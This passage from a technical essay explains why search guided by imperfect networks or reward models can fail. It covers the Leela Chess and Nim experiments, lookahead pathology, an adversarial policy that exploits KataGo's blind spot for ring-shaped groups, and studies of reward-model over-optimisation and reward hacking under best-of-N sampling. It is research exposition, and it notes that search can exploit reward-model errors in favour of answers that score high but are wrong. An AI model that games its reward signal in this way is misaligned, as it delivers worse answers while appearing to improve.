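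This is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the error, but it may not fully explain it. With the change, the network also solved about a third of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before, where there was no solution to suppress. Part of the gain may therefore come from favouring attacking moves, which are common in puzzle solutions. Forgotten puzzles appear in other Leela networks too, but Sandmann and colleagues tested the causes in only one.

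Leela then searched from each forgotten puzzle, first with its normal priors and then with priors from the second-to-last layer. The table gives the share of puzzles in which Leela played the right first move.

| Positions searched | Normal priors | Priors from the second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 43.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% |
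| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% |

The last layer's error delays the solution but rarely prevents it. With the normal priors, 71 puzzles remained unsolved at every search budget. Removing the last layer would still be a mistake, because that layer makes the network much stronger in ordinary play.

The search can correct these errors because the right moves still have substantial priors, with a median of 0.16. In the worked example, the search first visits a move with such a prior after about 15 simulations. In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, the value network rated the position after the correct move above the one after the policy network's choice.

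Sandmann and colleagues also ran the search that Leela uses in training. On average, it gave 93% of its visits to the correct move, so training on these positions would have raised the correct moves' priors. They think the positions probably never occurred in Leela's training games, which is a reason to train on puzzle positions directly. In 49 puzzles the training search missed a winning solution, mostly because the value network rated the resulting position as lost.

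As an extra safeguard, Leela's training search initially values untried moves at the root as certain wins, so in practice it evaluates each of them at least once. Sandmann and colleagues note that reasoning models learning from complete sampled solutions have no comparable correction, so a correct solution turns up only as often as the model's own probabilities allow.

### A game that the networks fail to learn

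In chess, the search can usually find the right move even when the prior is mistaken. Zhou and Riis looked for a game in which the networks would help the search much less, and chose Nim. In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. It is an *impartial game*, meaning that both players have the same moves available in every position.

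A simple calculation gives perfect play. A player writes the heap sizes in binary, one below the other, and counts the 1s in each column. The player to move is losing if every column has an even number of 1s, and otherwise can win by making them all even. Adding or removing one counter can change who is winning, and if one heap is hidden, the others give no clue to who is winning. Such odd-or-even rules, called *parity* functions, are hard for neural networks to learn.

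Zhou and Riis trained their own version of AlphaZero on starting positions with five, six and seven heaps, of sizes 1, 3, 5 and so on. They could check every output against the known solution. On five heaps, the value network eventually identified the winner in about 90% of positions. On six heaps its accuracy was a little over 60%, and on seven it stayed near 50%, no better than guessing. The policy network for seven heaps also found winning moves hardly more often than random choice would.

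Good play from the starting position can hide such gaps. Zhou and Riis distinguish a *champion*, which wins from the normal start, from an *expert*, which finds the best move in any position that can arise. A champion can steer games towards familiar positions. Zhou and Riis connect its weakness in unfamiliar positions to attacks that have beaten strong Go programs.

Two further experiments on five heaps tested whether the networks were the cause. In the first, Zhou and Riis replaced both networks with tables that stored a separate entry for each position. The policy table became about twice as accurate as the policy network, but the value table did no better than the value network. In the second, they gave each player separate heaps, so that the best strategy was always to take one counter. The networks learned this game within ten rounds of training, but it is easier in every respect, so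 their success doesn't show that parity caused the difficulty.

The training searches also used only 50 to 100 simulations per move. With c near 0.25 and the value of untried moves starting at 0, a move competing with a favourite valued at 0.6 would need a prior of about 0.24 to get a visit within 100 simulations, unless root noise helped it. Too little exploration may therefore explain some of the failure. The policy table did learn with the same settings, but only on five heaps. Zhou and Riis used one type of network, which reads the heaps in order although their order is irrelevant. They don't claim that AlphaZero's method could never master Nim.

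### Moves that the search tries and abandons

A search can miss a winning move without starving it. In one five-heap position, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the largest heap. The policy network gave 97.4% to taking eight, which loses, and at most 0.2% to the winning move. Zhou and Riis report that the search still missed the winning move after 4 million simulations, and blame the mistaken prior. They also describe a six-heap position in which the policy network gave 47.4% to a losing move, but the search eventually succeeded. Their percentages translate into the following approximate visit counts for the winning move:

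| Simulations | Five-heap position | Six-heap position |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 3 |
| 256 | 1 | 3 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 3 |
| 65,536 | 1 | 35,000 |
| 4,194,304 | 9 | 4.16 million |

In the five-heap position, the search tried the winning move within the first 64 simulations. That is early for a move with such a low prior, but the four moves the policy network ranked highest all had values of −0.74 or below, so an untried move starting at 0 would soon have overtaken them. If the value network had evaluated the winning move accurately, at close to +1, the search would have returned to it immediately, but it made no second visit in 65,536 simulations. The value network must therefore have badly underestimated the resulting position, and the low prior then made further visits very rare.

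In the six-heap position, the value network also scored a losing move too high, at 0.62. The search probably kept exploring that move until deeper simulations revealed the error. By 65,536 simulations, the winning move had more than half of all visits.

At the start of the seven-heap game, the priors were almost equal and every value was close to 0. After 4.2 million simulations, two of the winning moves had roughly 48,000 and 27,000 visits, about 1% each. The search had tested both thousands of times without recognising either. (The paper names a third winning move, taking seven from the heap of nine, but the correct move there is to take three.)

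In none of these examples did a long search fail to try a winning move at the root. Searches may more often miss a later move in a winning line. In a game between Leela and Stockfish, White could force checkmate in five moves, but Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions. The correct first move had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, and a value almost equal to that of the favourite, so the search must have visited it many times. A very low prior on one of White's later moves could have kept the search from finding the mate, although Zhou and Riis don't report those priors. They note that a traditional alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

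## Does a longer search correct a mistaken value function?

A longer search usually corrects the mistake, because positions tend to become easier to evaluate as a game goes on. A value network may give a wrong estimate for a chess position in the middle of an exchange but a correct one two moves later, when the captured pieces have left the board. A longer search replaces the early estimate with later ones, and if it reaches the end of the game, it can use the exact result.

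Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, measured the benefit in chess endgames with three or four pieces, for which published databases give the result of every position under perfect play. They tested Leela Chess Zero on every position where the choice of move could change the result. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. They used a strong network and a weak one that was saved soon after training began. The table gives the number of mistakes in three of the endgames, each with between 1.5 and 5 million positions.

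| Endgame | Weak network, no search | Weak network, 400 simulations | Strong network, no search | Strong network, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against rook | 141,104 | 3,750 | 4,011 | 46 |
| Rook against rook | 177,263 | 6,097 | 252 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 474,896 | 41,763 | 20,884 | 423 |

In queen against rook endgames, search removed almost 99% of the strong network's mistakes. The remaining mistakes were all in positions where the checkmate to aim for or avoid was many moves away.

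A short search can also overturn a correct first choice. In one position, a pawn move won and a king move only drew. Leela's policy network gave the pawn move a slightly higher probability, but its value network scored the king move higher, at 0.146 against 0.105. The search chose the king move at every budget up to 1,600 simulations. At about 2,200 simulations the tree was deep enough to confirm the win, and from 2,700 on Leela played the pawn move. Haque and colleagues found that deeper searches eventually overcame such errors in the endgames they examined, though the end of the game is unusually close when so few pieces remain.

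### How looking further ahead can make decisions worse

In some games, a deeper search chooses worse moves, an effect called *lookahead pathology*. *Minimax Pathology and Real Number Minimax Model* (2004) credits Beal with first observing it, in work published in 1980, and Nau and Pearl analysed it soon afterwards. They studied *minimax* search, which scores the positions a fixed number of moves ahead, then works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move that scores best for them.

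A single step shows how errors can grow. Suppose White has two moves and both lose, and the guide misreads each resulting position 10% of the time, independently. White's position looks won if at least one of the two looks won, which happens with probability

1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

The opposite error, where a won position looks lost, becomes slightly rarer. If one of White's moves wins and the other loses, the position looks lost only if the guide evaluates the winning move wrongly and the losing move correctly, which happens 9% of the time. One move further back, Black has to choose, and 19% of the positions with White to move that Black should aim for now look won for White.

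Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found that searching deeper can lead to worse moves in a game that Pearl had devised for another purpose. Two players take turns cutting a board of random 0s and 1s in half and throwing one half away. When a single square is left, the player who moved last wins if it contains a 1. Counting the 1s gives a reasonable evaluation, which becomes much more accurate as the board shrinks. Even so, Nau calculated that searching deeper led to worse choices more often on larger boards, unless the search came within one move of the end of the game.

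The decline can be calculated for a simpler value function that misclassifies 10% of positions at every depth. In Nau's version of the game, the share of 1s is set so that both players have a reasonable chance of winning. A program choosing between a winning move and a losing one in this game chooses correctly 90% of the time if it looks one move ahead, 86% with three moves, 81% with five and 75% with seven.

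Chess programs had nevertheless improved for years by searching deeper. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) used simulations to find which properties of a game most affect whether deeper search makes play worse. According to the summary in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022), the harm is greatest when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions have dissimilar values and the evaluations are coarse. *Pathology in Minimax Searching* (Kaluža, Luštrek and colleagues, 2007) had found the same tendencies.

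The one-step calculation suggests why. With ten losing moves instead of two, a lost position looks won 65% of the time. If neighbouring positions are similar, a player with one winning move usually has others, and a position with two winning moves looks lost 1% of the time, compared with 9% for a position with one. Coarse evaluations produce many ties, which the program has to break at random.

In chess, neighbouring positions are mostly similar, since a player who is a queen ahead usually stays ahead for the next few moves. *Lookahead Pathology in Real Time Path Finding* (2006) describes this similarity as the usual explanation for why deeper search doesn't make decisions worse in real games. Real games can also end at many different depths, so a deeper search reaches more positions with known results. *An Explanation of and Cure for Minimax Pathology* reports that deeper search stops making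 decisions worse if each position has a high enough probability of ending the game.

Nau and colleagues found situations where looking ahead made decisions worse in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the eight-puzzle, in which a single player slides numbered tiles into order. Bulitko's *Lookahead Pathologies for Single Agent Search* had already shown that this can happen without an opponent, even if the guide never overestimates the distance to the goal. *Pathology in Single Agent Search* (2005) reports that Bulitko later observed the effect in the eight-puzzle with a neural network as the guide.

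### Averages in Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero's kind of search averages the evaluations below a move, whereas minimax passes the best one upwards. Nguyen and Ramanujan asked whether averaging prevents lookahead pathology. They tested UCT, a standard form of Monte Carlo tree search without a policy network. At each position, UCT follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · √(log N / n),

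where the symbols have the same meaning as in AlphaZero's formula. A larger exploration constant c spreads the visits more evenly. At the end it plays the move with the highest average.

The test was an artificial game, the *critical win-loss game*, in which every position is a win for one side or the other. If the player to move is losing, they are still losing after any move. If the player to move is winning, one move, picked at random, is guaranteed to keep the win, and each of the other moves loses it with probability γ, the *critical rate*. At γ = 0 no move is a mistake, and at γ = 1 each winning position has only one correct move.

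Suppose γ = 1, every position offers two moves, and White must choose between a winning move and a losing one. The table gives the share of positions in each branch that are won for White.

| Moves after White's choice | Winning branch | Losing branch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The gap between the winning and losing branches halves with every move, because the deeper layers are mostly positions that follow a blunder. If the search spreads its visits evenly, most of them go to these deep layers, and the averages for the two branches become almost equal. The winning branch keeps a small lead in each complete layer, but a search usually stops partway through a layer, so its choice can depend on which positions it happened to visit.

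This happens even if the guide evaluates every position perfectly. Nguyen and Ramanujan's theorem states that at γ = 1, UCT with a budget of N simulations shows lookahead pathology whenever

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N)),

even with a perfect guide. The bound is enormous. It is about 330 for a hundred simulations and 233,000 for ten thousand, although the evaluations themselves lie between 0 and 1. A constant of that size forces the search to ignore what it learns. A program with a perfect guide would do better to evaluate each move once and stop.

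In the experiments, much smaller exploration constants were often enough to make longer searches choose worse moves. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each setting and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. Their imperfect guide scored each won position by drawing at random from the scores Stockfish gives to won positions, and did the same for lost positions. At γ = 1, longer searches made worse decisions with every exploration constant tested. At γ = 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves per position and large constants, and at γ = 0.5 it almost never happened. With a perfect guide, longer searches made worse decisions only when the constant was large, so the guide's errors seem to contribute at smaller constants.

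Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether this effect occurs in real applications. They estimated critical rates in chess with deep Stockfish searches, and 40 to 50% of the positions they sampled had a rate above 0.9. Later in the game, however, the rates clustered near both 0 and 1, whereas the artificial games kept one rate throughout. Their simulated guide also scored neighbouring positions independently, and UCT has no policy network to direct visits towards sensible moves. In Pearl's board-splitting game, where minimax fails, UCT showed little or no pathology. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting accuracy against search budget before relying on a longer search.

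### Errors that a whole region shares

If the errors are independent, averaging at least makes them smaller. When each of n evaluations has an error of standard deviation σ, their average has an error of standard deviation σ/√n, so averaging a hundred evaluations reduces the typical error to a tenth.

But a network may misread some feature that all the positions in a region have in common. Each evaluation then contains a shared error as well as an independent one. If the shared error has variance τ², the average has an error variance of

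τ² + σ²/n.

With σ = τ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the error is 0.42 for one evaluation and 0.30 for the average of a hundred. It is still 0.30 for a million, because averaging reduces only the independent part of the error.

A shared error does no harm if it raises the scores of all the available moves equally, since their order stays the same. It does harm when some moves lead into the affected region and others avoid it. Similar true values among neighbouring positions protect minimax from lookahead pathology, but a search cannot average out errors that those positions share.

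### A blind spot in KataGo

The best-documented example comes from Go. KataGo is an open-source program that learned the game by AlphaZero's method. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program, the *adversary*, to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, and it planned its moves by using KataGo's own policy network to predict KataGo's replies. It first played early, weak versions without search, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with up to 131,072 visits per move. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

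An earlier adversary had won by getting KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Wang and colleagues added a rule that prevents such passes and trained a new adversary, which found a different weakness. The table shows how often the new adversary won with and without the rule.

| KataGo's visits per move | KataGo with the passing rule | Ordinary KataGo |
|---|---|---|
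| No search | 100% | 100% |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 97.3% |
| 1 million | not tested | 82% |
| 10 million | not tested | 72% |

The figures in the first two rows come from about a thousand games each. Those in the last two rows come from 50 games each, so they could be off by ten points or more. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays better than any human once it uses more than 128 visits. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

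The adversary plays Go badly, and its success against KataGo depends on one pattern. A novice on the research team beat it, and it reached the rank of a beginner on a public Go server. It used only 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary places a small group that looks doomed, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. In one game that a Go expert on the team analysed, the adversary set up the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Just before move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

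KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that programs like it have trouble judging groups that loop round and connect to themselves, which are very rare in normal play. Wang and colleagues found some support for this inside the network. A few channels in one layer responded very differently to positions containing a ring than to almost identical positions in which a small change broke the ring.

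The same pattern explains why more visits helped so little. Most of the positions KataGo's search examined would have contained the ring, so the value network would have made the same mistake in nearly all of them. Only lines that reached the capture could reveal the mistake.

### What more search achieved against the adversary

The falling win rates in the table don't by themselves show that KataGo judged rings better with more search. The adversary planned its moves as if its opponent didn't search, so its predictions of KataGo's moves became less accurate as KataGo searched more. KataGo might also have built fewer rings for unrelated reasons.

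To separate these explanations, Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move against an earlier version of the adversary. In each game, the Go expert identified the last position from which KataGo could still win, and KataGo searched it again with larger budgets. More search did improve its choice of move. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000 and eight with 500,000.

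The adversary also learned to set deeper traps. In 25 games that the earlier adversary won, KataGo's last chance to prevent the capture came an average of 6.4 moves before it. In 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo with ten million visits, the average was 8.4. If each turn offers ten plausible moves, searching two moves further multiplies the number of lines by a hundred.

Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits per move, and gave it a billion visits in each. It still chose a losing move in all five. KataGo would eventually find the right moves with unlimited search, but these results indicate that it would need far more visits than is practical.

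### The same mistake in other programs

Other Go programs had the same blind spot. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the adversary was still planning its moves as if it were playing KataGo.

People could use the weakness more reliably. The Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then won 14 out of 15 against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would be virtually certain to win. He used the same strategy to defeat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and other players have since beaten several more programs.

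Several separately trained Go networks evidently misjudged the same ring-shaped groups of stones. Using a second network to check the first one's choice, as in double Q-learning, may therefore miss the error.

### Search without an opponent

The adversary needed about a million training games to find and perfect its attack. KataGo had been available since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness before. Ordinary opponents were trying to play good Go, which seldom produces rings.

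A single-agent search, such as a program looking for a solution to a mathematics problem, finds its value function's mistakes by favouring high scores, even though no opponent is looking for them. It also has more freedom to reach them than a Go program does, because it chooses every step. In Go the other player chooses every second move, so KataGo can't simply steer towards whichever position its value network rates highest.

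The rules of Go also correct the value network's error once a search reaches the capture of the ring, because the captured stones are removed from the board. When only a reward model scores a language model's answers, a longer search can't correct the reward model's errors in this way, because even the score of a finished answer is an estimate.

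## When does best-of-N sampling start to make answers worse?

In best-of-N sampling, the generator answers the same prompt N times, with enough randomness that the answers differ, and the program returns the answer that the reward model scores highest. The generator and the reward model don't change, so N is the only setting. In the invented example with rare exploits, expected quality peaked at a little over 40 candidates, but the peak for a real reward model has to be measured.

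### How far best-of-N moves the output

Researchers often report the search pressure in best-of-N as a KL divergence instead of a number of samples. The usual formula for the divergence between the winning answers and the generator's ordinary answers is

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive it, let u be the share of ordinary answers that score lower than a given answer. For an ordinary answer, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. For the winner of N, the probability density at u is N · uᴺ⁻¹, because any of the N samples may be the winner and the other N − 1 must all score lower. This density is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability. The average of log u over the winners is −1/N, so the average logarithm of this factor is log N − (N − 1)/N.

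| N | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 100 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |

Each tenfold increase in N adds about 2.3 once N is large, however good or bad the reward model is.

The derivation assumes that no two samples tie, so the formula is exact only if each possible answer has a negligible probability and its own score. Many papers treated it as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that it is an upper bound. In their example, a generator gives two answers equally often and one scores higher. Best-of-N returns the higher-scoring answer with probability 1 − 1/2ᴺ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. The formula gives 5.91 for a thousand samples and keeps growing as N increases. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language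 Models*, gives the same bound and bounds for other measures of divergence.

If the most likely answer has probability δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. When δ is one in a million and N is 100, the error is at most 0.02. The formula is therefore accurate for long texts, which a generator rarely repeats word for word, but it can be badly wrong for short outputs such as a single number.

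Beirami and colleagues also show that the answer best-of-N picks outscores a fresh sample at most N/(N + 1) of the time, which is about 99% for N = 100. Beyond that, more samples mostly change which answer wins among those the reward model scores in its top 1%, so the effect of a very large N depends on how well the reward model ranks those answers.

### An early decline on school mathematics

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues reported a decline with a verifier for grade-school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve. They trained a generator for only two passes through the training problems, because its solutions became less varied with more training. They then used it to generate 100 solutions to each problem and trained the verifier on them.

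Cobbe and colleagues found that when a verifier with 6 billion parameters chose among sampled solutions, accuracy on test problems rose as the number of solutions increased to 400, then began to fall. They usually used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit with a modest amount of computation. Choosing among 100 improved accuracy about as much as making the generator thirty times larger.

They suggest that a very large sample contains wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly, and that this risk eventually outweighs the benefit of more search. The accuracy curve alone can't confirm this explanation, but another of their results makes it plausible. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which led them to suspect that verifiers often rely on fairly coarse cues instead of checking the solution thoroughly.

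### A gold reward model in place of people

To learn what moves the peak, researchers need to measure the true quality of the winning answers for many values of N and many reward models. Using human judges would be expensive, because the differences in quality are small and detecting each one takes many judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. They called it the gold model and defined true quality as its score.

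They then trained smaller reward models, the *proxies*, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict the gold model's preferences. They used 100,000 pairs of answers, always labelling the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept back a tenth of the pairs for testing. A generator with 1.2 billion parameters answered a wide range of written instructions, and the gold model scored the answer that a proxy scored highest. Gao and colleagues shifted the scores so that the generator's ordinary answers averaged 0.

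As N grew, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. Gao and colleagues also trained the generator by reinforcement learning against the same proxies and saw the same pattern. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, they fitted the gold score R with two formulas:

- for best-of-N, R(d) = d(α − βd);
- for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d).

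The constants α and β depend on the proxy. In the best-of-N formula, α is the initial gain per unit of d, and β sets how quickly that rate falls as d grows. If scores are normally distributed, the gain should start out proportional to d, because the highest of N normal draws grows roughly like √(2 log N).

Gao and colleagues chose both formulas because they fitted the data, and didn't derive them from a theory. But they chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to N = 60,000 well. The formula for reinforcement learning can't hold for very small d, because its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero.

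### Where the peak lies

The slope of the best-of-N curve is

R′(d) = α − 2βd,

which is zero at d = α/(2β). Putting this back into the formula gives a peak height of α²/(4β). The KL divergence at the peak is α²/(4β²), and the gain has disappeared entirely at d = α/β, where the divergence is four times as large. (One caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

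For example, with invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2. That is a KL divergence of 4, which takes about 147 samples to reach.

| N | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.00 |
| 147 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 0.66 |

The gain would fall back to zero only when N reached about 24 million. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of N, so drawing several times too many samples loses little quality and mainly wastes computation.

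### What moved the peak

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. As the number of parameters grew, β fell smoothly, roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number, and the highest gold score rose. In reinforcement learning, the same α fitted every proxy size. The gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), so with a larger proxy, and therefore a lower β, it peaked at a larger d.

More training data also raised the gold score and reduced over-optimisation, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times didn't help, but using 8,000 different ones helped substantially. Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that proxies with the same prediction error on new comparisons are equally robust to selection, whether their accuracy comes from size or from data.

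The size of the generator mattered less than the researchers had expected. The 6-billion-parameter generator started from better answers than the smaller one and gained less from selection. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller one's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both. The researchers tested only these two sizes.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the answers and to over-optimise them. A divergence limit that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed to be safe for the other. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores at first and a higher gold score at its peak. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect on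 the gold score as stopping training earlier, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart, because independent, normally distributed noise couldn't make the gold score fall. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

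### One riddle and the limits of a gold model

The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and single prompts can behave quite differently. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters chose these answers:

| N | Winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
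| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer to the riddle is the sponge, but the gold model scored the pothole higher. Because the experiment measures quality by the gold model's score, the best answer in the table is the one selected from 30,000 samples. A person would say that answer is worse than the one selected at N = 10.

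An experiment with a gold model can't detect errors that the gold model and the proxy share. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out the difference between gold labels and what people want, and that correlation between reward models may limit how well the results transfer. Correlation is likely here because the gold model and the proxies all came from the GPT-3 family. With people as judges, the decline could well begin earlier than in the fitted curves. The training labels were also perfectly consistent, unlike human judges' labels.

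### How much selection the training data can support

Gao and colleagues had no clean formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If a developer has M preference comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K, they prove in a simplified model that the average gain in true quality can't exceed

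σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among the possible answers, and p is the probability that an answer is relevant to the prompt. In the model, the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed.

The bound combines a limit from the divergence with a limit from the data. If the original generator's choices don't depend on quality, a system within a divergence of K from it can gain at most σ√(2K), even with perfect information about the answers. The data limit arises because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a particular prompt. Because qualities are independent in the model, the comparisons contain no information about any other answer. A guide can at most find the best of those 2pM answers, and the highest of that many normal draws is about √(2 log(2pM)) standard deviations above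 the average.

Aouad and colleagues also construct a procedure whose gain grows at the same rate, apart from a constant factor. They conclude that the divergence budget should grow in proportion to log M. A smaller budget leaves some information in the comparisons unused, and a larger one risks over-optimisation.

For best-of-N, the KL divergence is close to log N − 1, so this advice can be restated as a number of samples. Under the upper bound, ten times as many comparisons could support up to about ten times as many samples. The procedure they construct has √M where the upper bound has M, so the factor would be only about three. Since the constants are unknown, neither calculation gives a safe N for a particular reward model.

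The gold score also never falls in this model, because its guide gives an answer the average score if the comparisons contain no information about it. Search pressure beyond the budget is wasted but does no harm. In practice, the gold score falls because trained reward models give some unfamiliar answers high scores. The formula can therefore indicate roughly when more search pressure should stop helping, but not how much damage it does afterwards.

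### Testing the revised law

Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They collected 300 comparisons for each of up to 1,000 prompts, which let them vary M from 600 to 300,000. They then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192.

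The highest gold score grew very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest proxy, the formula a + b√log M accounted for 99.2% of the variation in this highest score, compared with 80.3% for a formula using √M and 57.1% for one using M itself. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M by only 40%.

These results are strong evidence against growth in proportion to M or √M, but they distinguish √log M from log M much less clearly. With the smallest proxy, log M accounted for 99.0% of the variation, and it fitted slightly better than √log M when the comparisons contained random errors. With the two larger proxies, √log M fitted better when the comparisons had no errors. The general pattern also held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and when they replaced best-of-N with a method that weights each answer by its score.

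The experiments tested the height of the peak but not its position, so the advice on how to set the divergence budget is still based mainly on the theory. They also located the peaks by choosing N with the gold scores, which developers don't have in practice. Like the earlier study, they used a reward model in place of human judgments, although it was much larger than the proxies and came from a different model family.

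### Newer reward models without an average decline

Experiments on mathematics and programming problems need no gold model because the answers can be checked. Yano and Ishibashi used a dataset by Brown and colleagues with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. They scored the answers with six reward models that ranked near the top of a recent benchmark, then simulated best-of-N by repeatedly drawing N answers from each pair's 10,000 answers.

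The table shows accuracy for four of the reward models. The last two columns cover only the problems on which Yano and Ishibashi found reward hacking, their term for accuracy that first improves and later declines.

| Reward model | All problems, N = 32 | All problems, N = 8,192 | Problems with hacking, N = 32 | Problems with hacking, N = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
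| Skywork, 4 billion | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Allen Institute, 8 billion | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Average accuracy rose for all four, even at twenty times the number of samples at which Cobbe and colleagues saw a decline, but the gains were small for a 256-fold increase in N. Accuracy fell sharply on the problems with hacking. Some fall is to be expected because the group is defined by hacking, but the size of this one shows that a rising average can hide large losses on some problems.

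The last column also depends on the design of the simulation. With N = 8,192, each draw includes more than half of the 10,000 stored answers. The result for a problem then depends heavily on whether the few highest-scoring answers in the collection are correct. A new collection could give a different result for the same problem.

Yano and Ishibashi's theory helps to explain why a decline may never appear in practice. The highest score among many normally distributed ones is roughly μ + σ√(2 log N), where μ is their average and σ their standard deviation. If correct answers have the higher average and incorrect answers the larger spread, the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at about

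N = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)],

where c stands for correct and w for wrong. In the earlier example, where the averages were 1 and 0 and the standard deviations 1 and 2, this gives a turning point at N ≈ 2. If the incorrect answers had a standard deviation of 1.25 instead, it would be at about 3,000, and with 1.1 at about 5 × 10²¹, which no one could reach. The formula is only a rough guide to where accuracy peaks, particularly for small N.

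In about 71% of the cases examined, correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers varied more. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, accuracy in these cases should eventually fall as N grows, though the decline may start only at an N far too large to use in practice. If incorrect answers instead have the higher average and the scores of correct answers vary more, accuracy falls at first and recovers at larger N.

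Results with a few samples are a poor guide to results with many. Going from one sample to two improves accuracy whenever the reward model scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one more than half the time, even if it ranks the highest-scoring answers badly.

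## How hard should a search press on an imperfect reward model?

With too little search pressure, a good guide goes to waste. With too much, the search finds the guide's errors. Suppose a generator solves a problem once in 100 attempts and the guide always recognises a correct answer. Best-of-N then succeeds 9.6% of the time with 10 samples and 99.3% of the time with 500. Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 is an exploit that outscores everything else. The search succeeds only if it draws at least one correct answer and no exploit, which has probability

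0.999ᴺ − 0.989ᴺ.

The search succeeds 9.5% of the time with 10 samples, 60% with 500 and 0.7% with 5,000. The success rate is highest, at 72%, with about 240 samples.
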